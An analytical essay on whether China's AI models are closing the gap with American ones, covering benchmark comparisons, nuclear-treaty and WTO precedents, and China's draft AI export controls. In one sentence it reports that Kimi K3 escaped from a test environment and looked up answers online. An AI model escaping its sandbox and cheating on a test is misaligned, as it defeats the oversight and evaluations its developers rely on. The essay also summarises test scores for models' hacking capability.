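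The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a longer lag. It measures each model's ability by how many questions the model answers correctly and how hard they are. In April 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI 2026). On the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the model appeared about as capable as American models that were two months old.

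Much of the difference comes from which tests are used. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78. Private tests are better evidence because developers can train on public ones, sometimes by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, similarly found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. CAISI belongs to the same department that issues the chip controls, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

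Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure and the starting date. The table uses figures from Epoch AI and Raschka, a Stanford University comparison reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute reported by The Decoder. The last row uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with readings from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

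| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, best American and Chinese models | 17.5 to 31.6 points (May 2023) | 2.7 percent (2026) |
| British institute, open models | 6 to 10 months (early 2025) | 4 to 7 months (2026) |
| Epoch AI, open models | 3 months (2025) | 4 months (since January 2026) |
| Raschka, at release | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
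| Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 points (October 2026) | 11 to 12 points (December 2026) |

China caught up a great deal after 2023, but since early 2025 its lag has mostly fluctuated by a few months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, but the measures disagree about that month. The jump in the last row may partly reflect a change in the index, but American companies also released stronger models in November. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep taking on harder work. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and the Chinese lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

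Chinese models were further behind in hacking, at least in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never ran its own code on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. A general measure of parity can therefore hide a gap in an ability that matters to armies and spies.

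All these figures cover only released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, the real American lead is longer than the published one, but outsiders cannot measure the difference.

The gap in resources is much larger and has recently grown. The United States had about five times China's share of AI computing power in early 2025. American private investment in AI was about 12 times China's in 2024 and 23 times in 2025, though these figures leave out government money. China could therefore soon match the United States in released models but remain far behind in chips for years. At that point, it might accept a freeze on capability, because it would lose little rank, but refuse a treaty that fixed each country's stock of chips, because that would lock in a large disadvantage.

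### What happened with nuclear treaties

China has reversed its position on this kind of question before. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to protect the three countries' nuclear monopoly. China was partly right about the motive, since President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviets would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. The Soviets showed no interest.

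China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, and it denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in similar terms when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The NPT would have let China keep its weapons, but China did not join until 1992, which suggests that its objections were not only about capability or rank.

China's capability therefore grew first, without a change in its policy. Its status rose next, when the government in Beijing took over China's seat at the UN in 1971, but it still did not join the treaty. Its policy began to shift after Mao Zedong died in 1976 and Deng Xiaoping turned the country towards trade and growth. China wanted foreign reactors, and in 1984 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the time it joined the NPT, it was also trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France, the only other recognised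 nuclear power outside the treaty, had by then announced that it would join.

The change of leadership fits the timing best, though the causes can't be separated in a single case where so much changed. The timing suggests that a Chinese lead in AI would not be enough to change China's policy if the same leaders kept the same view of American intentions.

The 1996 nuclear test ban also counts against the idea that China has to reach parity before it accepts limits. China signed the treaty even though it preserved America's much greater testing experience. (Neither country has ratified it.) China had just finished a series of tests for smaller warheads, and its leaders seem to have judged that they knew enough to deter an attack. AI may have no comparable point at which a country has enough capability. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a large one, but a model that defends computer networks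 has to keep up with the models that attack them.

### When the language outlives the condition

Members of the World Trade Organization decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, a status that entitles them to easier terms. China claimed it on joining in December 2001, when it had about 4 percent of the world's goods exports. In 2009 it became the largest exporter. In 2019 the Trump administration pressed big traders to give up the special terms in future talks. Brazil and South Korea agreed, but China did not.

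China made that concession only in September 2025, 16 years after it had become the world's largest exporter. It kept the developing-country label and the benefits it already had. It gave up little, because it had joined the WTO on stricter terms than most developing countries. For example, its limit on certain farm subsidies was 8.5 percent of a crop's value, while the usual limit was 10 percent for developing countries and 5 percent for rich ones.

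China probably values the label because it supports China's claim to speak for the Global South. China will have the same reason to keep talking about equal rights to AI after it catches up, so its statements alone will be weak evidence of its policy.

### Early signs

So far, China's rhetoric has not closely tracked the size of its gap with the United States in AI. In October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best American model, a columnist for the Chinese technology site DoNews mocked American companies for calling for brakes on AI while releasing one model after another, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face for Chinese models?"). He was no less suspicious at near-parity, though one columnist is weak evidence.

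Moonshot's decision to limit the same model's hacking ability looks more like the behaviour of a leader. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that this ability rose during general training, although the company had not set out to build a hacking model. Moonshot then removed security material from two stages of training. In the company's own test, the model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The cuts lowered its score by less than ten points, to 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of only 33.3 for Kimi K3.

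Moonshot has in effect promised to become more restrictive as it catches up. It explained its modest cut to Kimi's hacking ability by saying it does not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Under this rule, Moonshot can publish almost anything while it trails the best closed models. If it built the world's best hacking model, it would have to weaken the model or withhold the weights.

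Moonshot had good reason to appear careful, which is a simpler explanation than a change in China's outlook. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and looked up answers online. Beijing published its draft export controls on hacking tools only a week before the release, probably too late to affect the training unless officials had warned the company privately.

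Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November but did not release the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. This could be the start of a retreat from openness, though Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max on its own servers in 2025 while publishing smaller models. It sells cloud services, so charging for its best model is ordinary business.

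The draft export controls of October 2026 are better evidence of the state's position. The proposed bans cover models trained on what Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) calls Chinese core data, and AI that generates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they also cover agents that serve national defence and core government work. Few governments would export any of these freely. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry exempted technology that developers have already published as open source, so anyone can still download open models such as Kimi.

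The ministry's description of the revision as routine is only partly convincing. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), counts the July 2025 revision as the fourth since China first issued the list. The first three came over 22 years, the fourth followed after 19 months, and the new draft came 15 months later. In 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added the kind of recommendation algorithm the app uses to the list. China banned exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets in 2023 and restricted exports of methods for making battery materials in 2025.

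China leads the world in magnets and batteries, and in both it has restricted the know-how that would help others catch up. This is the best available evidence that it would do the same with AI. China has continued to talk about openness while imposing these restrictions. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) presents the new controls as a way to protect core technologies while the country remains committed to "high-level openness".

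Chinese officials have also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025. The officials feared both leaks and arrests. The fear of arrests was reasonable whatever China thought about sharing AI, because Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief at America's request in 2018.

### What would tell the predictions apart

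The most useful observations are those on which the predictions disagree.

| What to watch | If the objection fades | If it persists | If China restricts others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model leads on private tests | Beijing supports a limit that also binds its own companies | Beijing rejects limits, and companies still publish their best weights | Beijing rejects limits on itself and keeps the best weights at home |
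| Washington offers a common ceiling and an end to chip controls | China accepts once it is level | China refuses even when level, citing distrust or growth | China accepts only if it can still control its own exports |
| China issues later export lists | They cover mainly weapons and hacking | The exemption for open source stays | Partners such as Kenya need licences for ordinary models |
| Chinese officials speak about equal rights | They continue | They continue | They continue |

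A Chinese company may withhold model weights simply to earn more revenue, so its decision would suggest a change in China's position only if there were evidence that the government was involved. If China stopped publishing strong models while it was still behind, fear of misuse or a shortage of money would explain that better than a wish to protect a lead.

A setback would also help show whether rank or distrust guides China's position. If Chinese models fell a year behind because American companies had far more chips for automated research, concern about rank should make the government keener on a common limit on AI, while distrust should make it more suspicious of one.

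The first new evidence may come from the final export list, which will show whether the ministry kept the exemption for open source. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. If Moonshot's next model comes closer to the American frontier in hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro did, it will test the company's promise.
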